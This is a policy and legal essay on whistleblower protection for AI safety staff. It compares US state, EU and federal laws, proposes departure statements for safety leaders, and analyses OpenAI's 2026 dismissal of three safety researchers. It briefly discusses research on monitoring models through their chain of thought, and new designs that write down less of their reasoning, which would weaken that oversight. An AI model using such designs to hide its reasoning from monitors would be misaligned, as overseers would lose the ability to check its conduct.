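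If the auditor raises such a matter, the company has 14 days to circulate the auditor's statement or ask a court to block it. A court can block the statement if the auditor is using it "to secure needless publicity for defamatory matter". Otherwise a copy normally goes on the public register.

### A proposal for two-sided departure statements

A similar rule could apply to the head of safety at a large AI developer, whether or not the company is publicly listed. The proposal below is based on the auditor rules. No AI law contains it, and no legislator or campaign group appears to have put it forward.

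1. When the person with main responsibility for the company's safety framework gives up that responsibility for any reason, including an internal move, the company publishes a statement within four business days.
2. The statement gives the date, whether the person resigned, moved or was dismissed, and who now holds the same powers.
3. The company describes any unresolved disagreement from the past two years in which the person formally objected to a decision about training, testing, safeguards or release. If there was none, it says so.
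4. The company gives the leader a copy by the day of publication. Within ten business days, the leader can reply with a letter that confirms the account or identifies what is wrong with it. The company publishes the letter within two business days of receiving it.
5. The company puts dangerous technical details and trade secrets in a confidential annex for a regulator.
6. No contract can prevent the leader from writing the letter or punish them for it.

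Candela changed jobs on about Monday 24 March 2025, so under this rule OpenAI would have had to publish its statement by Friday 28 March, and his reply would have been due by 11 April. Outsiders would have known who had taken over before OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April, the day Candela himself announced his move. If his later account is complete, the section on disagreements would have read "none".

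The comparison with auditors is imperfect because an audit firm is independent, has other clients and gives a formal opinion that the company needs. A head of safety is an employee who may own a large stake in the company and may never have had to approve anything formally. The third step therefore covers only formal objections, so it works best at companies that already record them.

Privacy is the easiest objection to answer, because the proposal would not require a company to say why a leader left. A leader, unlike an audit firm, may have private reasons for leaving. If a leader resigned because of illness and had no unresolved dispute, the company would issue the same statement as it would for one who took another job. If there was also a dispute, the company would describe it and leave out the illness.

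Companies might also fear defamation claims, especially after a dismissal. The proposal limits this risk by asking companies to name the subject of a disagreement, not to assess anyone's conduct. US brokerage firms must already tell an industry regulator why they dismissed a broker, which is riskier. In *Rosenberg v. MetLife* (2007), New York's highest court gave firms absolute protection from defamation claims over these reports. That encourages frankness but also protects a firm that lies. A better rule for AI companies might protect statements made in good faith and let a court block abusive ones, as in Britain.

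Explaining a safety leader's departure carries a greater risk of leaks than explaining an auditor's, since even a short description could reveal an unreleased model or a weak safeguard. The confidential annex would help, and the law could also allow a delay. Listed companies can already delay reporting a serious cyberattack if the US Attorney General tells the SEC in writing that disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety. Under SEC guidance, requesting a delay does not extend the deadline. A similar condition would stop AI companies from using the exception whenever the news was embarrassing.

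Most statements would probably become formulaic. Companies already announce directors' resignations with a stock sentence denying any disagreement over operations, policies or practices. A leader negotiating an exit might agree to the same sentence in return for money, despite the sixth step's provisions on contracts. But a stock sentence is more useful when the leader has to choose whether to confirm it, because if evidence of a dispute emerged later, it would be clear who had endorsed a false account.

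The harder objection is that people might stop being candid before anyone leaves. Managers who know that a formal objection may become public could discourage staff from making one, or settle disputes in unrecorded conversations. The safety leader might soften a warning to protect the company from bad publicity. Unlike the rule for auditors' clients, the proposal doesn't require companies to report resolved disagreements, which reduces this risk but cannot remove it. A company's review body depends on frank objections, so the rule could lead to worse safety decisions even as it makes departures easier to understand.

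For this reason, a legislature might reasonably start with only the first two steps. Publishing the date, the type of exit and the successor's name raises few privacy or secrecy problems and gives nobody a reason to hide an objection. For the first few years, the statements about disagreements could go in confidence to a regulator, which could compare the two sides' accounts and check whether companies were recording fewer objections than before.

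## Taking a concern to a government, and protection from retaliation

A safety leader who thinks a company is hiding a danger can report it to a government, whether or not the company ever discloses a dispute. Anyone can send such a report, but the law protects only some people from retaliation, which means dismissal, demotion or other harm done to someone because they raised a concern. The protection depends on where the person works and what they report, so it is worth asking five questions in order:

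1. Does the law cover this person, given their job, where they work and whether they have left?
2. Does it cover this kind of concern?
3. Does it protect reports to the office or person they have in mind?
4. What could they win if the company retaliated?
5. How long would they have to bring a claim?

A "no" to any of the first three generally rules out protection under that law, though another law may still apply.

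### The laws that may apply

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects certain staff at companies that train the largest models. It works alongside section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, which protects employees in any industry who report violations of the law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 but does not appear to contain its own protection against retaliation. Staff in New York have to rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which is already in force. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315, but the answers for Illinois below come from the state's general Whistleblower Act. A lawyer should check whether SB 315 adds anything to them.

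The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Each member state implements it through national law. According to Kodama and Chen, the enforceable protection applies to employees whose contracts fall under EU law, so someone employed in San Francisco could report to Brussels but probably could not claim that protection.

Two US securities laws also protect whistleblowers. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers staff at listed companies, which now include Anthropic and the parents of Google DeepMind and xAI, but not OpenAI. The Dodd-Frank Act covers people who report securities violations to the SEC, even if their employer is private.

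### Who has protection

| Law | Former employees | Contractors | Senior managers | Time limit for a retaliation claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Unclear | No, unless a court treats them as employees | Yes, if they are employees | One year to complain to the Labor Commissioner, usually three to sue |
| New York, section 740 | Yes | Yes, for individuals without their own employees | Yes | Two years |
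| Illinois, Whistleblower Act | Partly, against interference with future jobs | Generally no | Yes | None in the act itself, so general limits apply |
| EU directive | Yes | Yes, including subcontractors | Yes, including non-executive directors | Set by each member state |
| US securities law | Yes, under the Labor Department's Sarbanes-Oxley rules | Often | Yes | 180 days under Sarbanes-Oxley, generally six years under Dodd-Frank |

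California's limits matter most, because so many frontier AI staff work there. SB 53 reserves its fullest protection for "covered employees", the staff responsible for critical safety risks, who can also use its internal channel. A head of safety clearly qualifies, but it is less clear who else does. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, suggests that a broad reading could include anyone working on information security, while a narrow one might cover only part of the safety team.

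Other employees can still report a violation of SB 53 under section 1102.5. That section applies even if reporting problems is part of the person's job, which matters for safety staff because a company could otherwise argue that they were only doing their work.

SB 53 doesn't mention former employees. Section 1102.5 forbids a new employer to punish someone for a report they made in an earlier job, but it doesn't settle what the old employer may do to someone who speaks up after leaving. A leader in California who plans to report therefore has good reason to do so before their last day. SB 53 also bars a company from signing a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report, which should include exit papers signed while the leader is still employed.

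SB 53 does not protect contractors, some of whom do important safety work. LawAI notes that frontier companies often use contractors to attack models to find weaknesses and to run safety evaluations. The law does not protect staff at outside evaluators either.

All these laws protect senior managers, but senior managers may find it harder to collect a reward. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in large cases. It generally will not pay officers or compliance staff for information that reached them through the company's own reporting system, with some exceptions, such as when they wait 120 days before going to the SEC.

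### Violations and dangers

All of these laws protect reports of some kinds of illegal conduct. The reporter does not have to prove a violation, but must have reasonable grounds to believe there is one (or, in Illinois, a good-faith belief).

SB 53 helps whistleblowers partly by making more conduct illegal. A large developer breaks the law if it ignores its own safety framework or fails to report a critical safety incident on time. It also may not make a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. LawAI points out that employees can for the first time correct such a statement, but only by telling the authorities.

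The EU directive bans retaliation against people who report acts that break a rule or defeat its purpose. It also protects people who report a reasonable suspicion of a breach that has not yet happened. US securities law is narrower. It protects someone who reports a safety problem only if the problem also involves something like fraud or a breach of SEC rules.

The laws differ more over dangers that may be legal. Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, but the danger must result from a catastrophic risk. That risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must meet the law's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack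 or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

Senator Chuck Grassley's proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would use the test of a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. California uses almost the same words but adds conditions, so the dispute is over those conditions. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the federal test is better suited to uncertain AI risks, and note that US law has used it for government employees for decades without requiring a catastrophe.

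A federal appeals court helped define the federal phrase in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010). Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, had warned that staff shortages endangered the public. The court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might occur and how serious it would be. It did not require a prediction of 50 deaths from one incident.

According to LawAI, California's conditions exclude a risk of 49 deaths and any cyberattack that a person directs, however large. LawAI says they may also exclude a model that threatens hundreds of people separately and at different times, because there is no single incident. New York's general law, by contrast, can protect someone who warns of significant harm to one person.

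One argument for California's approach is that a numerical threshold looks clearer than vague terms like "substantial" and "specific." Under those terms, a company might reasonably worry that an employee who lost an argument over a product would describe it as a public danger and send trade secrets to several agencies. SB 53 also sets a minimum for the severity of the harm but not for its probability, so an employee can report an unlikely catastrophe if it is foreseeable and material.

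A high threshold is less clear in practice than it seems, because an employee may know that a model failed a test without having any sound way to estimate how many people it could hurt. Section 740 has also applied the vaguer test to private employers in every industry in New York since 2022. The federal standard seems better for deciding whether to protect someone who reports a concern, because the authorities can still dismiss a weak report. A high threshold makes more sense for deciding when a government may halt a model.

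### How SB 53 narrowed

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Tech Policy Press) also objected to the limits on who could report and what kinds of harm they could report.

SB 53's wording is easier to understand alongside SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, which the governor vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 counted contractors and unpaid advisers as employees if they worked on assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical harm. SB 53 uses nearly the same phrase to limit which employees it protects.

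The legislature does not appear to have explained the change. The act's findings call for "targeted interventions" that balance AI's benefits and risks, and warn that employees' reports might contain information that could threaten public safety. Those are reasons to keep reports confidential and the law modest, but they don't explain why a contractor who finds a danger should have less protection than an employee who finds the same one. LawAI suggests a possible benefit: people responsible for these risks may make better-informed reports. An authority could get the same benefit by giving more weight to reports from those people.

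### Where a report goes

A concern can lose its legal protection if an employee reports it to the wrong recipient. For reports of a danger that breaks no law, SB 53 lists four eligible recipients: the California Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, and a colleague who is also a covered employee and has authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not list the state's Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives companies' incident reports and must let the public report critical safety incidents. The Attorney General is therefore the safer first recipient for a covered employee's warning about such a danger.

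Covered employees can also call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, and the office refers calls to the appropriate authority. The office can pass written reports to the legislature, the governor, federal agencies or other state agencies, but must weigh the risks to trade secrets and security. California exempts the reports from public records requests.

New York protects reports to almost any public body, including legislators and law enforcement agencies, but an employee generally has to make a good-faith effort to notify the employer first. Exceptions apply if, for instance, the danger is imminent and serious, or the employee reasonably believes that a supervisor already knows and will do nothing. Companies' incident reports under the RAISE Act will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The Illinois act protects reports to government agencies and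 to supervisors, officers and directors.

The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can report anonymously in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, which helps when the original report lacks technical details the office needs. Under the EU's whistleblower directive, national authorities have to acknowledge a report within seven days and usually respond on the substance within three months. Those deadlines may not bind the AI Office because it is an EU body, but a report to it qualifies for the same protection from retaliation.

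Companies that signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice have also promised not to retaliate against anyone who gives authorities information about systemic risks from their models, if the person has reasonable grounds to believe it is true. As Kodama and Chen quote it, the promise covers "any person" whose information comes from work for the company, which should include contractors and former staff. It applies even if the company has not broken the law. But the code is voluntary, so a person who faces retaliation may not be able to sue to enforce the promise.

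Few figures are available on how often people use these offices. The European Commission does not appear to have published any for its tool. From 1 January 2027, California's Attorney General must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about covered employees' reports. The SEC received 24,980 whistleblower tips in its 2024 financial year, but two people sent more than 14,000 of them, and the total does not show how many concerned AI.

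It is also uncertain what the offices can do with a report. LawAI found that the Office of Emergency Services had no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, that the Attorney General had no clear mandate to intervene if nobody had broken a law, and that no federal agency had established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. The EU's AI Office is better placed because it can demand information from companies and fine them.

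### Why the press is different

Most laws that protect private-sector whistleblowers list who may receive a report, and journalists are not on the list. Boeing dismissed two auditors after they told the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer* about problems with the company's financial controls. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a federal appeals court held that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect disclosures to the media.

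Chambers had also spoken to a newspaper, but she was a federal employee. The federal whistleblower law protects "any disclosure" that qualifies, unless it is classified or another law forbids it. The board that hears federal employees' appeals ordered her reinstatement in 2011. An AI company's head of safety would not have this protection for speaking to a reporter.

The usual reason for taking a concern to an agency rather than the press is that the agency can check the claim without publishing it. This matters for AI because an article might reveal how to get around a safeguard. The argument is weaker if the agency has no power to act or doesn't understand the test, which is partly why the EU protects people who go public as a last resort.

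### What a whistleblower can recover

An employee in California can ask a court to stop retaliation while the case continues. Under SB 53, the judge must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other covered employees into silence, and an appeal does not suspend the order. An employee who wins can recover legal fees as well as damages. A private lawsuit is probably a larger deterrent than the state's penalty for retaliation, which is only $10,000 per violation. LawAI doubts that this penalty would deter a company with revenue above $500 million, and contrasts it with the maximum of $1 million for breaking SB 53's other rules.

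New York and Illinois allow reinstatement, back pay and legal fees, and New York adds punitive damages for wilful or malicious retaliation. The EU directive requires full compensation under national law. Sarbanes-Oxley offers reinstatement, back pay and compensation for other losses, while Dodd-Frank doubles the back pay. But Dodd-Frank protects only people who reported to the SEC before the retaliation, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), so someone who told only the board would not qualify.

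A report about a danger does not count as a retaliation claim. To use Sarbanes-Oxley, an employee of a listed company who loses their job after emailing the SEC about a false statement must file a complaint with the Labor Department within 180 days. In 2020, California extended its deadline for complaints to the Labor Commissioner to one year (Schweller, 2020, *California Passes Bill With Whistleblower-Friendly Anti-Retaliation Provisions*).

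### Congress in December 2026

The United States still has no federal whistleblower law written for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, S. 1792 (U.S. Congress, 2025), on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Twenty-two groups have urged the committee's chairman to support the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chuck Grassley).

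The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. They could take concerns to Congress, the Justice Department or their own employer, and someone who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. The bill would also bar agreements that force such disputes into private arbitration.

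*Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) describes protection for disclosing "failures to respond to substantial dangers". An employee might therefore have a weaker claim while the company is still investigating the danger in good faith.

In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the committee and a recorded vote but that any one senator can block. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on 5 November. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the attempt but does not identify who objected. According to the article, whistleblowers would have six years to file a claim under the bill.

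In June, Grassley and Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues say this version improves on the original bill by covering contractors, but according to both Luskin and Legal 500, the original already covered them. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that lawmakers were still negotiating additions to the defence bill at the start of December. The amendment will take effect only if the final text includes it.

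Staff at companies with federal contracts may already have some protection under 41 U.S.C. 4712, which covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety made to Congress, an inspector general or certain other officials. Congress wrote the law with public contracts in mind, so a court might not apply it to a danger from a commercial model. The Congressional Record shows that the Senate took up S. 874, which would protect contractors when a federal employee orders the reprisal.

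Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a broader safety bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), in July. It would require developers to undergo assessments by independent organisations and let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict AI development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven other bills from the same package cleared the House Science Committee that month, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor Grassley's bill appears to have had a recorded vote by early December.

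The package began as a draft that would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models. Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". This could weaken whistleblower protection indirectly. For example, if Congress overrode SB 53's duty to publish accurate safety information, a company that published a false test result would no longer be violating that duty, and an employee would have one fewer violation to report. New York's section 740 would be more likely to stay in force because it applies to every industry.

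By December, Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws, and Obernolte had not agreed to her changes, according to Politico reporting cited by Lau and colleagues. President Trump had already ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws, but the order did not repeal any of them.

In the Senate, talks between Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar on a separate safety bill had stalled by late September. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that any committee action would have to wait until after the November election. Democrats then won both chambers. Any bill not passed before the new Congress begins in January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

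### A misreported test

Suppose the head of safety at a large AI developer resigned on 1 December 2026. Before leaving, they learned that managers had discarded the worst results from a test of whether a model could help an amateur make a poison. With those results included, the test suggests that someone could use the model to seriously hurt a few people, but not dozens. The false result appears only in an internal summary. The company followed its published framework, and the former head of safety knows of no law the company broke.

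The leader now wants to write to a government. Each row of the table is for a leader who worked in the place concerned. In the last column, one fact changes: the company publishes the false result in the safety report for the model's launch, and the managers know it is false.

| Law | Result stays internal | Company publishes the false result |
|---|---|---|
| California | No protection: the danger is too small and there is no violation | The concern qualifies, but protection for a former employee is unclear |
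| New York | Probably protected, after notifying the company | Still protected, and the report may also breach the RAISE Act from January 2027 |
| Illinois | The concern probably qualifies, with limited protection for a former employee | Little change |
| EU directive | Doubtful, unless the misreporting defeats the AI Act's purpose | A stronger case, because the company may have concealed an inadequate evaluation |
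| US securities law | No protection | Possible, if the false result also misled investors |
| Grassley's bill, if enacted | Probably protected, if the company failed to respond to the danger | Probably still protected |

After publication, the leader can point to a materially false statement under California law, but that law is no clearer about people who have left. The leader's position in New York hardly changes, because the law there already protected a reasonable warning about a specific danger and covered former employees. The leader would still have to explain how the model could hurt someone, since a dishonest spreadsheet isn't a public danger in itself.

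The change also affects the risk of a lawsuit over trade secrets. A federal law gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets to the government in confidence, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The leader can't easily rely on this immunity while the result stays internal. After the company publishes its statement, the leader can send the Attorney General the evidence that it is false, though a lawyer should first check which documents the leader was entitled to keep.

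## Judging a dismissal that the company does not fully explain

Laws against retaliation do little unless someone can establish why a company dismissed an employee. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company says they mishandled sensitive information, but the researchers believe it dismissed them because of their work on safety. Most of the evidence that could show why they were dismissed is in OpenAI's files.

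### Three researchers at OpenAI

All three had prominent roles in OpenAI's safety work, though none of them ran it. Korbak and Balesni studied whether people can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering. Wang co-led the company's work on safety cases and coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development. Later, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition that used the term.

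In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing new AI designs that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni circulated it inside OpenAI and helped write a similar one, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing the second proposal with him. This account comes from *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation reprinted by Hindustan Times.

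Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that METR would get too little access, while Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from OpenAI's intellectual property. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, so Korbak needed to talk to him for his job. They talked on OpenAI's internal chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that the company says it had not approved. Balesni says Greenblatt was the person OpenAI's investigators later named as a suspected leaker, which Greenblatt denies.

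| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August | METR publishes its report on the attack | Public |
| 1 September | *The Information* reports that OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique that reveals less of its reasoning | Public, though OpenAI's chief scientist called the story "confused" |
| Later in September | OpenAI opens a leak inquiry. Its security staff question the three, among others, and ask the three to unlock their personal phones | The *Journal*, partly from the researchers |
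| About a week after the phone checks, and by 1 October | OpenAI dismisses all three in simultaneous meetings | Neither side disputes the dismissals |
| 1 October | The *Journal* breaks the news, and OpenAI says that three people, whom it does not name, mishandled sensitive information | OpenAI's statement |
| 8 October | The three publish an open letter | Public |
| 9 October | OpenAI's research leaders reply | Public |

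Neither side disputes that the three had openly criticised OpenAI, that the company had assigned Korbak to work with METR, or that Wang had access to an executive's email.

OpenAI's allegation is broad. In the reply of 9 October, which The Indian Express (2026) printed in full, its research leaders wrote that the three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They also referred to a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", but did not describe it or name the policies. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns.

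The researchers say they received nothing in writing. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. Balesni says the company told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. Both say managers also cited their use of disappearing messages on Signal.

Wang says OpenAI's reason for dismissing her was that she had opened an executive's email. According to her account in *Financial Express*, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and IT never acted on her request to remove that access. She says she opened one sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source for *The Information*. They also mentioned a rumour about a shared board-level memo and wrote that nobody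 at OpenAI had raised it with them.

Unnamed people told the *Journal* for its first story that the three gave confidential information to an outside safety organisation. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes that story in his newsletter, thezvi, and adds that OpenAI said the misconduct went further than sharing information with an outside group. This implies that OpenAI makes the same allegation, but its published statements do not include it.

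Nobody has publicly shown that any secret reached Greenblatt or METR, or identified who talked to *The Information*. Nor has anyone shown that the researchers' views on safety influenced the decision. A company can use a genuine leak inquiry to get rid of its critics, but critics can also break rules.

None of the three researchers appears to have sued by early December. They had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to stop working with outside evaluators, but in November the company announced a pilot programme for such evaluators. That is mildly reassuring on this point, but it does little to explain why OpenAI dismissed the researchers.

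### How a court would test the claim

Employment in California is normally "at will", so a company can dismiss someone for any reason the law does not forbid, or for no reason. An employee who claims retaliation has to connect the dismissal to something the law protects.

Under both SB 53 and the state's general whistleblower law, the employee must first show that a protected report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal, though it need not have been the main reason. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. Clear and convincing evidence is a much higher standard than "more likely than not".

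California's Supreme Court confirmed in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022) that employees suing under the state's general whistleblower law do not also have to prove the company's stated reason false. The US Supreme Court similarly held in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) that whistleblowers suing under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act do not have to prove that the employer intended to retaliate.

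The standard matters most when a dismissal has two real causes. Korbak's messages may have broken a policy, and his managers may also have been tired of arguing with him about METR. If those arguments included a protected report that contributed to the decision, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed him for the messages even if he had not made the report.

**Protected report.** On the public facts, this is the weakest part of the researchers' case. California law does not list outside evaluators as recipients of protected reports, and it protects a complaint to a manager only if the complaint concerns a violation of law or, under SB 53, a sufficiently grave danger. The researchers have described warnings about an industry trend and disagreements over access, but they have not identified a law that they told OpenAI it was breaking.

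They may have made other reports in private. In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about how closely it monitored its models. If one of the three had told a manager about similar conduct, with reasonable cause to believe it was unlawful, the report could qualify. That would be true even if the manager already knew, because the California Supreme Court held in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023) that reporting a known violation still counts.

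**Knowledge.** A court would ask whether the people who decided on the dismissals knew about a particular protected report. OpenAI has not said who those people were. It did know more generally that the three were critics. Its research leaders praised "their willingness to speak up and challenge ideas", and Balesni had posted Greenblatt's proposal in a channel that included the chief scientist.

**Timing.** Under another section of California's Labor Code, a dismissal within 90 days after certain protected conduct is presumed to be retaliation unless the employer rebuts the presumption. For these dismissals, the 90 days would go back to about the beginning of July and include much of the argument over METR. But the dates fit OpenAI's account equally well, since the dismissals came a month after the article in *The Information* and a week after the phone checks.

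**Comparable staff.** OpenAI cannot have dismissed everyone who signed the pacing petition, so supporting it was evidently not enough to get someone dismissed. A better comparison would be with colleagues who used Signal to talk to evaluators or opened a message meant for someone else. The researchers would have strong evidence if OpenAI had tolerated this from people who never criticised it, but a much weaker case if it had dismissed them too. The security team questioned other employees in the same inquiry, but there is no public account of what those employees had done or what happened to them.

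**Consistency of the reasons.** Courts can treat shifting explanations as evidence that the stated reason is a pretext. Podcast host Rob Wiblin made this argument about OpenAI, which dismissed three researchers at the same hour. He thought the reasons they reported being given were weak and differed from person to person, while OpenAI later referred to a larger breach. These discrepancies suggest a pretext, but one inquiry can uncover different violations by different people, and a company may hold dismissal meetings at the same time so that nobody can warn the others.

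OpenAI's public explanation has also stayed much the same, but it is too vague to check. It does not fit well with what the researchers say OpenAI told them. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the company alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not link the dismissals to its communication with METR. Korbak says that communication was the only reason he was given at the time. A spokeswoman later said that OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox in itself. The company may object to what Wang did with that access, but it has not said so.

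To meet the "clear and convincing" standard, OpenAI would need the investigators' findings, the policy as it stood that summer, and records of how it had handled similar cases. A press statement would not be enough. The researchers wrote that internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time". If they are right, OpenAI would find it harder to prove that Korbak broke a clear rule. It also could not justify the dismissal with misconduct it discovered only afterwards, though such misconduct might reduce any compensation.

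### Two earlier dismissals

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* summarises the *Wall Street Journal*'s report on the dismissal.

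This accusation is much more specific than the one against the three researchers. An investigator could interview the colleague, read the messages and check how OpenAI had handled other discrimination complaints. The accusation is also much more damaging to her reputation, which is a fair argument against asking companies to publish more. Even if OpenAI did fire her for her objection, the dismissal might have been lawful. Erotica is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53, so she would probably have been protected only if she had reasonable cause to believe that the launch would break some other law.

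Leopold Aschenbrenner's case is closer to Balesni's. OpenAI dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 after an internal investigation. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported at the time that it was not clear what they had allegedly leaked.

Aschenbrenner gave his account that June on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in an episode that thezvi discusses in *OpenAI #8*. He said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, and had shared it with board members after a security incident. The company gave him a formal warning and, he said, later told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. The alleged leak was a planning document he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything he considered sensitive. OpenAI told the *New York Times* that the concerns he raised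 had not led to his dismissal.

Balesni also says he removed sensitive details before sharing his work with outsiders. Both men may be telling the truth and still have broken a rule, because an employee and a company can disagree about what is sensitive. In Aschenbrenner's case, outsiders at least know which document was in dispute. thezvi argued that this openness made OpenAI look worse, and that the experience might have affected how the company handled the 2026 dismissals. If so, OpenAI may have decided that explaining less was safer.

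### Punishing leaks without silencing other staff

OpenAI has a strong case for enforcing confidentiality, even apart from keeping its designs from rivals and foreign governments. If safety staff could ignore the rules whenever they thought it would help safety, managers would have good reason to tell them less. Evaluators would also lose access, since companies will not open their systems to people who cannot keep a secret.

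OpenAI also has good reasons not to publish the evidence. A detailed explanation could lead to further leaks or defamation claims, or expose colleagues who gave evidence. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, which protects dismissed staff as well as the company. These three have given their own account publicly, but that does not oblige OpenAI to publish everything its investigators found on their phones.

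A vague explanation leaves other employees guessing what went wrong. If a colleague was fired for sending a model's design over Signal, employees who know this can avoid doing the same, but those who know only that the colleague "mishandled sensitive information" may stop talking to evaluators altogether, even about things the company wants them to discuss. A vague explanation can therefore deter useful conduct more than a strict rule would, even if the dismissal was justified.

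It is hard to say how far this has happened. Korbak told the *Journal* that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns, but he has an obvious interest in the dispute, and nobody has published a survey. Mowshowitz noted in October that people still at OpenAI had not commented. They could have been frightened, under instructions to keep quiet, or willing to accept the company's account. A fall in internal safety reports or in contacts with evaluators would be better evidence, but OpenAI publishes neither figure.

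A company can reduce the problem without discussing individuals. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. It could list approved messaging apps and the subjects staff must not discuss. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic told its staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures. OpenAI could also tell dismissed employees in writing why they were dismissed, since privacy does not justify withholding the reasons from them, even if it may justify withholding them from the public.

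### Who could examine the evidence

The researchers addressed their letter to three bodies. The board's Safety and Security Committee is the best placed of the three to investigate, because its members could read the security team's file and interview both sides without publishing anything. The Safety Advisory Group is less suited because it would be reviewing a decision that its members' own managers made.

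Some directors might have to recuse themselves. Balesni says he discussed his proposal with a board member, so that member could be a witness. Paul Christiano, who joined the committee in September, founded the research organisation that METR grew out of. He knows the subject unusually well, but OpenAI could reasonably object to his judging a dispute about contacts with METR.

The board could instead hire an outside investigator. It did this after dismissing and reinstating Sam Altman in November 2023, when the law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report. An investigation of this kind is only as credible as the investigator's independence and the questions it covers. In this case, the investigator could publish short answers to the following questions without revealing any secrets:

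1. Did a written policy forbid the conduct when it took place?
2. Does the evidence show that each of the three broke it?
3. How has OpenAI treated other staff who did the same thing?
4. Did anyone involved in the decision discuss the researchers' criticism of the company?
5. Did each of them hear the full allegation and have a chance to answer it before the dismissal?

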